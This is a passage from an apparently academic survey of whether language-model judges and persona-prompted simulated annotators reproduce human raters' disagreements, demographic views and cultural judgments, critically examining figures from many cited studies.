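Using several models instead of one should help if their leanings differ. For *TaP*, a project that generates Chinese preference data, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students and six language models label the same 300 pairs of answers. Any two students agreed on 77 to 80 percent of the pairs, and any two models on 90 to 96 percent. A student and a model agreed on 74 to 90 percent, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that model labels reliably reflect human preferences.

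In their figures, all six models agreed most with the same student (83 to 90 percent) and least with the same other student (74 to 80 percent). Six more people would probably have differed in which student they agreed with most, and one or two might have agreed most with the student the models matched least. If that student's labels count as preferences, adding more models to the panel does little to represent them.

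The procedure accounts for some of the gap. The students could choose a tie. Each model instead scored both answers on four criteria, in both orders, and the averages decided the label. Averaging smooths out chance variation and rarely produces an exact tie.

Models don't always agree more than people do. When three people and three judge models rated the stance of the same 200 texts, *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between two people and 0.79 between two models. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public collections. Two judges agreed on 74.0 percent of verdicts, which is within the usual range for people. The TaP pairs came from 65 models of very different sizes, so many pairs may have had an obvious winner.

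Even a wide model spread may contain fewer independent opinions than it seems to. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, and had 25 models answer 100 of the requests 50 times each. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly gave variations on "time is a river", with a smaller group on "time is a weaver". On average, the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models. Jiang and colleagues don't know the cause, but suggest shared data sources or training on other models' output. Writing answers is a different task from judging them, but models this similar are unlikely to bring 25 separate views to the loan question.

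### Where models do hesitate with people

The best evidence that models can disagree where people do comes from text classification. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders on material from 14 studies. It measured the models' disagreement on each text by Gini impurity, the chance that two labels drawn at random differ (0.42 for a seventy-thirty split). The models disagreed much more on the texts that had divided the coders. In the studies with more reliable coding, a model matched a held-out person about 89 percent of the time on clear texts and 66 percent on ambiguous ones. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the coding rules, not from faults of particular models. The models' disagreement matched the coders' text by text, unlike that of the hypothetical panel that splits on the wrong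 five questions.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, found a similar pattern in individual models' answers. Three annotators trained in law read 220 U.S. Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether it followed the text of a law or its purpose. They could choose either side or "Unknown/Hard to Say". Ten language models answered the same questions, and each chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often where the annotators had split two to one than where all three agreed, and most often where all three gave different answers.

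This relationship is real, and it held for models from five companies. But with only three options, any three different answers include one "Unknown/Hard to Say". When the models choose that option, they are therefore partly reproducing a label that an annotator had given, perhaps because the opinion barely touches the question. A text being hard to classify is also different from people wanting different things. A reader can see that an opinion is unclear without having any stake in it, while the thirty raters who chose B on the loan question may find both answers clear.

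JudgeProfile is closer to preference labeling. Cao and colleagues report that 19 judges split eight to eleven over two answers to a request for a home workout. All 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent verdicts on insight found A more insightful, but they weighted the two qualities differently. In general, two judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9 percent of comparisons of single qualities. Each judge's weights were stable across different halves of the data but differed from those of other judges. Cao and colleagues treat these differences as subjectivity, and on the workout request they do look like differences in taste.

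At least a third of the model judges dissented on 23.0 percent of the pairs. If people dissented on the same pairs, a developer could easily use the judges to find contested questions. Some of the findings count against this. The share of pairs with heavy dissent was highest, at 43.1 percent, on a benchmark for following instructions, where one can often check which answer complied. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent on which was more harmful. At least some disagreements between models therefore come from judges getting facts wrong. The result also depends on which models are on the panel, since dropping two very small ones removed a fifth of the contested pairs.

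Cao and colleagues asked seven people to judge 23 of the cases. On the 21 that had divided the models, two people agreed only 57.6 percent of the time. This is consistent with people and models disagreeing on the same cases, but the study included only two control cases on which the models had agreed. That is too few to show whether people agree more often when models do.

### Unanimous judges and divided readers

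*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) collected preferences from several people and several automated judges on the same 60 pairs of short stories. Both stories in a pair were written from the same premise, one by a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other by a model without that training. The pairs compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Seven students of English and psychology chose the story they preferred in each pair, without knowing which model wrote it. An automated judge made up of five configurations of three language models scored every story, and the higher-scoring story in each pair counted as its choice.

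The judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students gave those stories 55.2 percent of their votes. The students agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070), and individual students chose the reasoning model's story from 36.7 to 80 percent of the time.

Comparing 59 of 60 with 55.2 percent overstates the difference, because the first is a count of pairs and the second a share of votes. If the students had split four to three for the reasoning model on every pair, it would have 57 percent of the votes and a majority in all 60 pairs. But the judge's verdicts on the 20 DeepSeek pairs cannot all match the students' majorities. The students gave R1 60 of their 140 votes on those pairs. A majority takes four votes, so R1 can have won a majority in at most 15 pairs, whereas the judge chose it in 19.

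The paper gives reasons to doubt that the low agreement came from students not paying attention. The students spent minutes on each pair and voted unanimously on three pairs, not always for the same kind of model. Six of the seven had overall preferences that followed at least one quality, such as engagement or authenticity, far more closely than random clicking would. Like the judges in JudgeProfile, the students differed in how they weighed the qualities. Indifference may still have played a part, since they had to pick a winner even when they had no preference.

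All five judge configurations favored the reasoning models in 87 to 99 percent of the comparisons they didn't score as ties, even though the judge's prompt included a mixture of personas to vary its point of view. On an earlier collection of stories, the judge's scores had correlated fairly well with average human ratings (0.644). But those stories varied a good deal in quality, while the new pairs came from closely matched models, so the earlier result didn't show how the judge would behave when the choice is mostly a matter of taste. The judge tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which explains part of its preference for GPT-5 but not its preference for R1, whose sentences were about as long as V3's. The study has only seven readers, all from one university, and one method of judging, so it shows that a panel of models can be nearly unanimous where people are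 divided, but not how often this happens.

### Agreement with the average rating

Jiang and colleagues had many more raters per item. For each of 50 of their open-ended requests, they collected 25 quality ratings, from 1 to 5, on each of 15 answers, and 25 preferences on each of 10 pairs of answers, for a total of 31,250 labels. They compared these labels with the probability that each of 56 language models assigned to an answer, the rewards from six leading reward models, and the ratings from four LLM judges. All three kinds of score correlated with the average human rating, but the correlation was substantially weaker on the answers and pairs that raters disagreed about most.

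*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found a similar but smaller drop with five raters per conversation turn. Its judge matched the most common human score 38 percent of the time when three or four raters shared that score, and 34 percent when only two did.

Two answers may appeal to different people and still earn the same average. A reward model that scores them far apart will push training toward one of them without any human majority behind it. Jiang and colleagues chose the average because comparing it with the model's scores can expose this fault.

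Part of the drop may come from how Jiang and colleagues selected the disputed answers, though. They ranked answers by the entropy of their ratings, which is highest when the 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 and so average exactly 3. The averages of the most disputed answers therefore bunch near the middle of the scale, and any score correlates less well with numbers that hardly vary. For pairs, they measured disagreement as one minus the larger camp's share of the votes, counting half of any ties toward that camp. The loan question scores 0.30 and an even split scores 0.50, but a pair that every rater calls a tie also scores 0.50, so their "disagreed" pairs may include some where no rater had a preference. They got similar results with other ways of selecting the items, which makes the drop more credible but doesn't remove the bunching.

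The comparison also leaves the main question untested. Suppose half the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5. A judge that scores it 3 matches the average exactly, but its score doesn't reveal the split, because it would also give a 3 to an answer that everybody found mediocre. A weak correlation with the average shows that models are less accurate about contested answers, but not whether their scores vary more on those answers.

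The human labels for a direct test already exist. A researcher could give JudgeProfile's 21 judges the same 500 Infinity-Chat pairs and compare, for each pair, the share of people who chose each answer with the share of models that did. This would show whether the two groups split on the same pairs and whether their minorities are the same size. With 25 raters per pair, each human share is a rough estimate, but 500 pairs should be enough to reveal any relationship.

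## Which groups a simulated annotator resembles, with and without a persona

A simulated annotator that puts 70 percent of its probability on answer A to the loan question matches the raters' overall split exactly, but it could still be wrong about every group among them. Suppose 45 of the 50 raters over 40 prefer A, the written agreement, and 25 of the 50 younger raters do. The annotator's 70 percent is then 20 points too low for the older group, which favors A by 90 to 10, and 20 points too high for the younger group, which splits evenly.

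Even without instructions about whose view to take, a model gives answers closer to some groups' than to others'. Developers who want a particular group's judgment often add a persona prompt, which tells the model to judge as a person of a stated group or profile. This takes one more line of text, whereas recruiting raters from a small community is slow and sometimes impossible. The labels are useful only if they resemble those of the people the prompt describes. The studies that check this compare groups by race, gender, age and education, largely among raters in the United States. National and cultural differences are a separate problem.

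### The viewpoint of a model with no profile

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Eleven were base models, which only continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning trained further as assistants. Each model rated 7,210 short English texts on a five-point scale for how intimate a Twitter post is, how offensive a Reddit comment is, or how polite a work email is. The researchers also had about six human ratings per text, from 971 people who had reported their gender, age, race and education.

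The models had to answer with one of the letters A to E. The researchers recorded the probability a model gave each letter, so one query produced a distribution over the answers. They compared this with each group's label distribution, the share of its raters who chose each option for that text.

Their measure is the earth mover's distance (EMD). It treats a distribution as a pile of earth along the scale and counts how much earth has to move, and how many steps, to turn one pile into the other. For a scale of K points,

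EMD(p, q) = sum over k = 1 to K − 1 of |P_k − Q_k|

where P_k and Q_k are the shares of p and q that lie on the first k points. The similarity score is

s(p, q) = 1 − EMD(p, q) / (K − 1)

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 when the two lie at opposite ends of the scale.

Four men and four women rated one comment, an angry and sarcastic remark about laws on women's bodies. Two men chose the second point on the scale and two chose the middle. Two women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. If the five points count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, both groups average 0.375. The running shares over the first four points are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women. The differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to an earth mover's distance (EMD) of 1, so the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A judge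 that reproduced the men's ratings exactly would score 1 with the men and 0.75 with the women, whereas a comparison of averages would rate it a perfect match for both.

Without a profile, all the base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones resembled White raters more than Black or Asian ones. On average, similarity to White raters exceeded similarity to Black raters by 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving about 36 percent of the probability one step farther from Black raters' answers, and 0.047 is equivalent to moving about 19 percent. Over the three tasks together, every model was closest to raters with a college degree. The models resembled men and women almost equally, with gaps below 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest raters, and most instruction-tuned models to the youngest.

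The order of the groups is better established than the size of the gaps between them. Many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, and a distribution based on one person has all its weight on a single point, which a prediction can easily miss. Five raters' labels spread over several points, so most predictions land near some of them. When the researchers kept only one randomly chosen label per group for each text, the gaps shrank, and for a few base models they changed sign. Every instruction-tuned model still matched White raters better than Black raters. The larger figure for base models therefore mostly reflects how many people rated each text.

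The ordering also depends on the task. All twelve instruction-tuned models were closer to White raters than to Black raters on politeness and intimacy, but only nine were on offensiveness. Nine of the twelve were also closest to raters with a high school education or less on offensiveness. "White and college-educated" is a fair description of the models' average tilt over these three tasks, but it doesn't fit every task.

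### Dialect as an unstated profile

A user's writing can also reveal their group. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and converted the texts into African American Language with rule-based tools that speakers of the variety had checked. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the conversion. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

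Some of the reversals would matter in practice. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied "1234", but when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer higher.

When prompts were in African American Language, the reward models also scored replies in White Mainstream English, the paper's term for what is often called standard American English, above replies in African American Language. An assistant trained on these rewards would learn to answer speakers of African American Language in standard English. Some users may want this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English. A developer who assumed that every Black user wanted replies in dialect would be inferring a preference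 from a group label.

Results on human-written texts are mixed. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, six reward models favored the standard version, nine favored African American Language and two had no clear preference. These texts came without prompts, so they differ from the material reward models learn from. Speakers who checked one of the conversion tools gave its output only a middling score for naturalness (3.01 out of 5), so some of the drop in accuracy on converted texts may be a reaction to odd spelling. The test also assumes that conversion doesn't change which answer is better. It is plausible that reward models handle African American Language less reliably, partly because Mire and colleagues found little of it in the datasets that train these models, but nobody has yet tested this on prompts and answers that its speakers wrote.

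### Persona prompts as a remedy

If a model leans toward some groups by default, telling it whose view to take might correct this. Occhipinti and colleagues gave the same 23 models profiles with one or two attributes, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White". For each text, they computed the model's similarity to the named group's labels with the profile and subtracted its similarity without the profile. A positive result means the profile moved the model toward the group.

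The profiles modestly improved ten of the eleven base models, by 0.014 on average, and the effect was positive for every racial, gender and educational group. The gain was larger (0.032) on a stricter measure, which counts only whether the model's most likely option is the group's most common one. The improvement therefore wasn't merely a result of base models spreading their probability widely, which makes them overlap with almost any group.

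With profiles, five of the twelve instruction-tuned models improved, two stayed the same and five got worse, so the average effect was close to zero. But profiles moved these models toward White raters, men, and raters with a high school education or a college degree, and away from women, Asian and Black raters, and people with graduate degrees. Resemblance to Black raters fell the most (−0.033), which means that models told to answer as a Black person resembled Black raters less than the same models did with no profile.

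Most of the loss came from offensiveness ratings. On these, the profile reduced the model's resemblance to Black raters by 0.074 and to Asian raters and women by 0.035. A drop of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30 percent of the probability one step away from the raters' answers. The combined profile of a Black woman caused the largest drop, 0.087. On politeness, no minority profile reduced resemblance.

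Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that persona prompts help majority groups and hurt minority ones. The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for the gains. In a second version of the experiment, the model stated the identity itself in a short interview ("I am White") before rating the text. For instruction-tuned models, the effect was negative for all sixteen groups, including White raters and men, and the loss for Black raters grew. The losses for people with graduate degrees also fit the majority-minority pattern poorly.

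Among the instruction-tuned models, larger ones were more similar to raters in general (a correlation of 0.85), but across all 23 models, size was almost uncorrelated with how much a profile helped (0.016). The largest had 70 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the much bigger commercial models. Occhipinti and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to instruction tuning, because the base models didn't show it and each came from the same family as its tuned counterpart. Simulated annotators are nearly always instruction-tuned, because base models follow a judging prompt poorly.

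### How far a persona should move a model

A faithful persona would shift a model's ratings by as much as the group's ratings differ from everyone's. Occhipinti and colleagues compared that shift with the actual difference. The figures below are on a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original five-point scale equals 0.25.

| Task and group | How far the group's raters differ from the overall mean | How far the persona moves instruction-tuned models |
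|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Intimacy, Black | +0.048 | +0.030 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than average, but only by about a fifth of a step. The Black persona moved the models' ratings about one and a half times as far. Women's offensiveness ratings were almost the same as the average, yet a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but the Asian persona raised the models' politeness ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping, in which the persona brings out what a model's training text associates with a group rather than how the group's members judge.

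Exaggeration alone doesn't explain why the Black persona did harm. A model that began at the overall average for offensiveness would start 0.052 below Black raters, and a shift of 0.080 would put it 0.028 above them, which is closer. On these numbers, the shift moves a model farther from Black raters only if its ratings were already more than 0.012 above the overall average.

The correlations fit this account. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more it reduced similarity (r = −0.93). On politeness, larger increases in ratings went with gains in similarity (r = +0.75), because the models had rated the emails far too low, at 0.38 on average against 0.58 for people, and almost any increase helped. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group really differs. A developer who saw similarity rise after adding a persona might conclude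 that the model had taken on the group's view, when the prompt had only corrected an unrelated error.

The same would apply to a preference label. Suppose a model puts 50 percent on A for the loan question, and a persona of an older person raises that to 75. That is closer to the older raters' 90 percent, but if a persona of a younger person also raises it to 75, the shift doesn't reflect a difference between age groups. To check, a developer has to compare the shifts for different personas with the real differences between the groups, which requires labels from both groups. These experiments used ratings of single texts, so it remains open whether personas distort choices between two answers in the same way.

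### Estimating a group's answer instead of playing a member

Developers can also ask a model, without assigning it a persona, what share of a group would give a certain answer. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats a group's view as the average of its members' judgments, an unknown number that both people and models can try to estimate.

One study used 120 online comments that at least 50 members of each target group had marked as toxic or not, and took the share of the group that marked a comment toxic as the true value. Other people and a range of language models, none of whom saw the ratings, then answered questions such as what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. For men, women and non-binary people, one estimate from a GPT model was closer to the true value than one person's estimate. For women's ratings, one model estimate was about as accurate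 as the average of three to five women's own labels.

This is a weaker result than it sounds, because a few raters are a poor guide to a divided group. Suppose one of the hundred raters, picked at random, labels the loan question. The label is either 1 (for A) or 0 (for B), while the true share is 0.70, so the expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging k random raters reduces it to 0.21/k. A model that always answered "60 percent" would have a squared error of 0.01, as good as 21 raters. But a model that only equals three to five raters has a squared error between 0.042 and 0.07, so it is typically off by 20 to 26 percentage points. It might report a 50-50 or 90-10 split instead of 70-30. On comments about which nearly everyone agrees, the same equivalence would mean a smaller error.

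Amin and colleagues write the error of an average of k estimates as

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

where V is the variance of single estimates around their own average and γ is the correlation between their errors. Only the last term shrinks as estimates accumulate, so the formula expresses the rule of thumb about low noise and high bias. Ten queries to a model are hardly better than one, while direct labels from randomly chosen members of a group lose when a developer can afford three of them and win when a developer can afford fifty.

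People are also biased when they guess a group's views. In the study, they consistently underestimated how many members would call a comment toxic. They did worse with a group they didn't belong to, especially when women predicted men's verdicts, while the model's error stayed fairly stable from one group to the other. If the alternative is asking outsiders what a group thinks, there is a good case for using a model.

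The case is weaker for small groups. Amin and colleagues also tested a model on 350 conversations, each judged for safety by more than a hundred raters. Its error rose steadily as the target group became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women, and was generally larger for less common racial groups. Human estimators significantly outperformed most of the models at telling, comment by comment, how non-binary people's verdicts differ from men's. Letting a model reason at length often made its estimates worse. The reasoning traces suggest this happened because the model shifted from estimating what share of people would object to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

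These findings are compatible with those on persona prompts because the studies tested different things. Occhipinti and colleagues compared whole distributions to see whether adding a profile improves the same model, while Amin and colleagues tested whether a model estimates an average better than a few people do. Amin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models described the spread of a group's opinions more accurately than they reproduced it through role-play. This suggests that a developer with the loan question would do better to ask "What share of people over 40 would prefer A?" than to tell a model to choose as a 60-year-old.

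That question has another advantage when raters choose between two answers, because the average then gives the whole distribution. An estimate that 70 percent prefer A is also an estimate that 30 percent prefer B, so the preference of the thirty raters is still recorded. On a five-point scale, an average can hide a divided group, as it did with the four men and four women. However, Amin and colleagues tested only toxicity and conversational safety, and they caution against extending their claim to politics, taste or cultural values without new evidence. Many of the style disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found in preference data are matters of taste.

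### Synthetic raters in the training data

A developer may want persona labels only to fill gaps where few members of a group have rated anything. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model, DEM-MoE, predicts the rating each rater will give from the text and learned representations of the rater and the rater's demographic profile. A small component selects two or three of several subnetworks, called experts, to make the prediction, so that different experts can specialize in how different groups judge.

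Before adding any synthetic ratings, Xu and colleagues checked how well persona-prompted models predict real people's ratings. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual ratings for the best of their four models and for a baseline that always predicts the dataset's average. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, except safety ratings, which ran from 1 to 3.

| What people rated | Always predicting the average | Llama 3.3 70B with personas |
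|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| Politeness of emails | 0.846 | 0.933 |
| Safety of conversations | 0.829 | 0.488 |
| How well doctors communicate | 0.873 | 1.015 |
| Toxicity of comments | 1.045 | 0.927 |

Llama beat the baseline on three of the five tasks, while the other three models beat it once between them in fifteen attempts. With a few exceptions, Xu and colleagues found no general gap in accuracy between common and rare groups, which looks more encouraging for minorities than the results of Occhipinti and colleagues. But the comparison did not include the same model rating the texts without a persona. Llama's accuracy may come mostly from reading the text well, and the persona may have added nothing or made the ratings less accurate.

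They then trained DEM-MoE on real and synthetic ratings together. Some versions mixed the two, some learned from the synthetic ratings first and then the real ones, and some gave each synthetic rating a weight that rose with its accuracy and the rarity of the group. Mixed and weighted training reduced the error on offensiveness and safety. On politeness there was little to gain, although one weighted version reached the lowest error. Synthetic ratings did not help with the doctor ratings, which depend heavily on a person's own experience of health care.

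So simulated perspectives can be useful, but it isn't clear that they help by representing different views. The safety dataset was one of the two that gained, even though it has the weakest link of the five between raters' demographics and their ratings. Personas chosen at random also helped more than personas the researchers selected to add variety. Both results suggest that the extra ratings helped mainly by making the estimate for each text more stable, which would do little for a group with its own view of doctors or politeness. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers label simulated ratings clearly, use them sparingly on personal subjects, and never substitute them for diverse human raters.

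### A rater's own record

A demographic profile gives very little information about a person. Two raters of the same age, race, gender and education may disagree on the loan question because one once lent money to a relative who never repaid it. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which a rater's own past ratings or stated values predicted new ratings better than demographic labels did. Similarly, in one comparison by Xu and colleagues, a simple statistical method that used only which rater gave which score did better on the doctor ratings than a Llama model fine-tuned on both the text and the demographics.

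In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate individual raters from their records. Thirty-two trained annotators made 4,200 judgments on pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, choosing A, B or "neutral", with three people judging each pair. They then watched a replay of their own work and explained their choices aloud. To simulate a rater, the researchers showed a language model one to eight of that person's earlier judgments, with or without the explanations, and asked it to predict the person's verdict on a new pair. Adding a log of the rater's clicks and reading times tended to make the predictions worse.

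Averaged over all the versions, a few past judgments raised accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness (to 48.0 percent) and 1.4 points on helpfulness (to 51.0 percent), compared with the same models without examples. The version the researchers recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained judgments, gained 9.9 points on harmlessness (to 58.1 percent) and 5.8 on helpfulness (to 55.8 percent). With everything else kept the same, examples from the rater being simulated gave higher accuracy than examples from somebody else, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Recording the explanations took about five times as long per item as collecting the click logs.

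The gains are smallest on items where a rater holds a minority preference. On 20 to 23 percent of the items, a rater disagreed with the majority label among the three raters. A simulation that always predicts the consensus gets all of these wrong. PersonaJudge got 36.7 percent of them right on harmlessness and 36.0 percent on helpfulness, slightly more than the third that random guessing among A, B and neutral would get right. The researchers offer these percentages as evidence that PersonaJudge captures individual views. The percentages show little of that ability, but it probably exists, because the paper reports further checks in which the simulated departures from consensus did follow the individual rater.

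He and colleagues also compared their simulations with a rule that always predicts each person's most frequent label. PersonaJudge did not significantly beat this rule on either task. A record may therefore help partly by showing simple habits, such as a rater often answering "neutral". Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" on one tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73).

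On both tasks, raters who often disagreed with the consensus were harder to simulate. If the thirty raters who prefer the gift without paperwork tend to be in the minority on other questions too, a simulation built from their records would be less accurate for them than for the other seventy. The study did not have raters judge the same items twice, so nobody knows how close the simulation came to the highest accuracy possible, or how many of the unusual verdicts it missed were raters' mistakes.

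## Culture and language: simulated labels compared with non-Western raters

The raters in the persona studies mostly lived in the United States and rated English texts. In other places a simulated annotator has more ways to go wrong. Suppose the loan question comes from a country where the split runs the other way: 70 of 100 local raters prefer answer B, the gift without paperwork, because asking a brother for a signed paper would insult him. A simulated annotator picks A, the written agreement. At least three failures could produce that label:

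- A reading failure. The model misunderstands the language. It might confuse the words for "lend" and "give", or miss that the phrasing of B is courteous.
- A knowledge failure. The model reads every sentence correctly but doesn't know that paperwork between brothers gives offense there.
- A taste failure. The model knows the custom and would describe it if asked, but it still ranks the careful, documented answer higher, as raters from another culture might.

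Fixing a reading failure takes translation or a model trained on more text in the raters' language, and fixing a knowledge failure takes facts about local custom. Neither remedy helps with a taste failure. A developer can tell the three failures apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Probe | Reading failure | Knowledge failure | Taste failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair in a careful English translation | Label changes to B | Label stays at A | Label stays at A |
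| Add a sentence that explains the custom | Label stays at A | Label changes to B | Label stays at A |
| Ask how many of 100 local people would prefer B | Poor estimate | Poor estimate | About 70 |

These probes aren't perfect. A translation can lose the courtesy that made B attractive, and a sentence about custom may hint at the answer the developer wants. One annotator can also have all three failures at once. None of the studies below ran all three probes on the same pairs, so they mostly narrow down the cause without identifying it.

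### Reading the language

The cleanest test of whether a model judge reads some languages worse than others keeps the content the same and changes only the language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports that Fu and Liu did this with parallel texts in 25 languages. A judge that read every language equally well would give an item the same score in each. Agreement across languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was lower for low-resource languages, which have little digital text to learn from, and neither larger models nor multilingual training improved it. Uneven translations may explain part of the disagreement.

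Mehrabi and colleagues then tested whether better prompts help. They had four open-weight judges score texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5, using nine prompting methods. Most of the texts were references written by people, so low scores mainly reflected the judge. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised one judge's average score by 0.83. On the same texts, it lowered another judge's average by 0.32, and the largest drop for any language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba.

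The four judges also disagreed about which prompting methods produced higher scores. For translated texts, their rankings of the methods correlated at 0.46 in English, French, German and Spanish, but at 0.04 in the 18 languages with the fewest resources, all of them African. Scores for reference texts bunch near the top of the scale, which makes the rankings noisy. Even so, a developer who finds a good prompt for one judge in English has little reason to expect it to work for another judge in Wolof.

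Researchers seldom study such cases. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched the main archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned LLM judges in their titles or abstracts. Only 33 used a judge to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and many of these used only one judge model. The review also found a tendency to trust the judges too much. It notes that LLM judges are least consistent in low-resource languages, where developers are most tempted to use them because expert raters are scarce.

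### Judging stories about five African communities

Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, tested LLM judges on text that the judges could mostly read. Seven language models wrote 199 short illustrated stories about people managing diabetes in everyday life in five African communities. The stories were in English, except for the Xichangana ones, which were in Portuguese, the language of formal writing in Mozambique. Nineteen people who identified with the communities and used their languages each scored about 40 stories about their own community for cultural fit, from 0 to 100. Five LLM judges, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories with the same guide, and the researchers averaged three runs of each judge.

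| Community | Agreement among raters (1 is perfect) | Correlation of the five judges with the raters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

No judge's correlation with the AmaXhosa raters was statistically significant once Ochieng and colleagues corrected for testing 25 combinations of judge and community. With about 40 stories, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.47 to pass so strict a test, so one between 0.26 and 0.40 may still be real, but it is too weak for a developer to rely on.

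Inconsistent raters can't explain the result, because the AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as the Luo raters did, and the judges agreed closely with the Luo raters. The judges' ability to read isiXhosa can't explain much of it either, since the stories were in English. The remaining explanations are knowledge and taste, and the group discussions with raters give some reason to suspect knowledge. One story described *umxhentso*, a traditional dance, as a food. Sadza, a Zimbabwean dish, appeared in stories about the Kikuyu, the Luo and the AmaXhosa. A judge that lacks this cultural knowledge could easily treat such errors as authentic local detail and score the story higher.

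Other faults are harder to spot because nothing in the story is false, so a judge has to notice what is missing to mark it down. An AmaXhosa rater described one such story as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

The Xichangana results show a different problem: raters gave the stories an average of 24.5, while the judges gave them between 60 and 69. Raters objected to Portuguese that used the gerund as Brazilians do, and to a character who wore a hat to a medical appointment, which one rater called disrespectful. Inflated scores don't necessarily change preference labels, because a judge that adds 40 points to every story still picks the same winner from any two. But they matter if a developer uses a cutoff. If the developer kept every story scoring above 50, the judges would approve many that the community had found inadequate.

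Model judges can also be stricter than native speakers. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) built models that teach ten African languages to English speakers, then had native speakers and GPT-5.2 score 100 answers in each language. The native speakers gave higher scores on most criteria, especially teaching quality and linguistic accuracy, and the gap was larger for Yoruba and Zulu than for most of the other languages. The scores were closer on coherence, which requires less knowledge of the language being taught. GPT-5.2 may have marked down correct words it didn't recognize, or the native speakers may have been generous. The comparison covers average scores, not individual answers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would have preferred the same answers as the native speakers.

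The same project built a preference dataset for these languages without anyone choosing between answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote every preferred answer in the roughly 31,000 training pairs, and small, weaker models wrote the rejected ones. The label "preferred" therefore records which model wrote the answer. Native speakers' preferences entered only through quality checks on random samples of the data.

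### A benchmark for reward models

A reward model has to recognize culturally suitable answers too, since it steers the assistant's training. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called CARB to test this. It has 8,576 questions in ten languages, and the model has to pick the one suitable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 percent. Strong language models wrote the suitable answers using reference material about the culture in question, and models wrote the unsuitable ones using material about the wrong culture. Three people checked 200 questions for each culture and agreed more than 80 percent of the time.

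The best system, the LLM judge Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5 percent. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a score, averaged 73.0 percent. Systems did better in languages with more resources. They did best on safety and worst on values, where results also varied most between cultures. The values questions came from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion poll.

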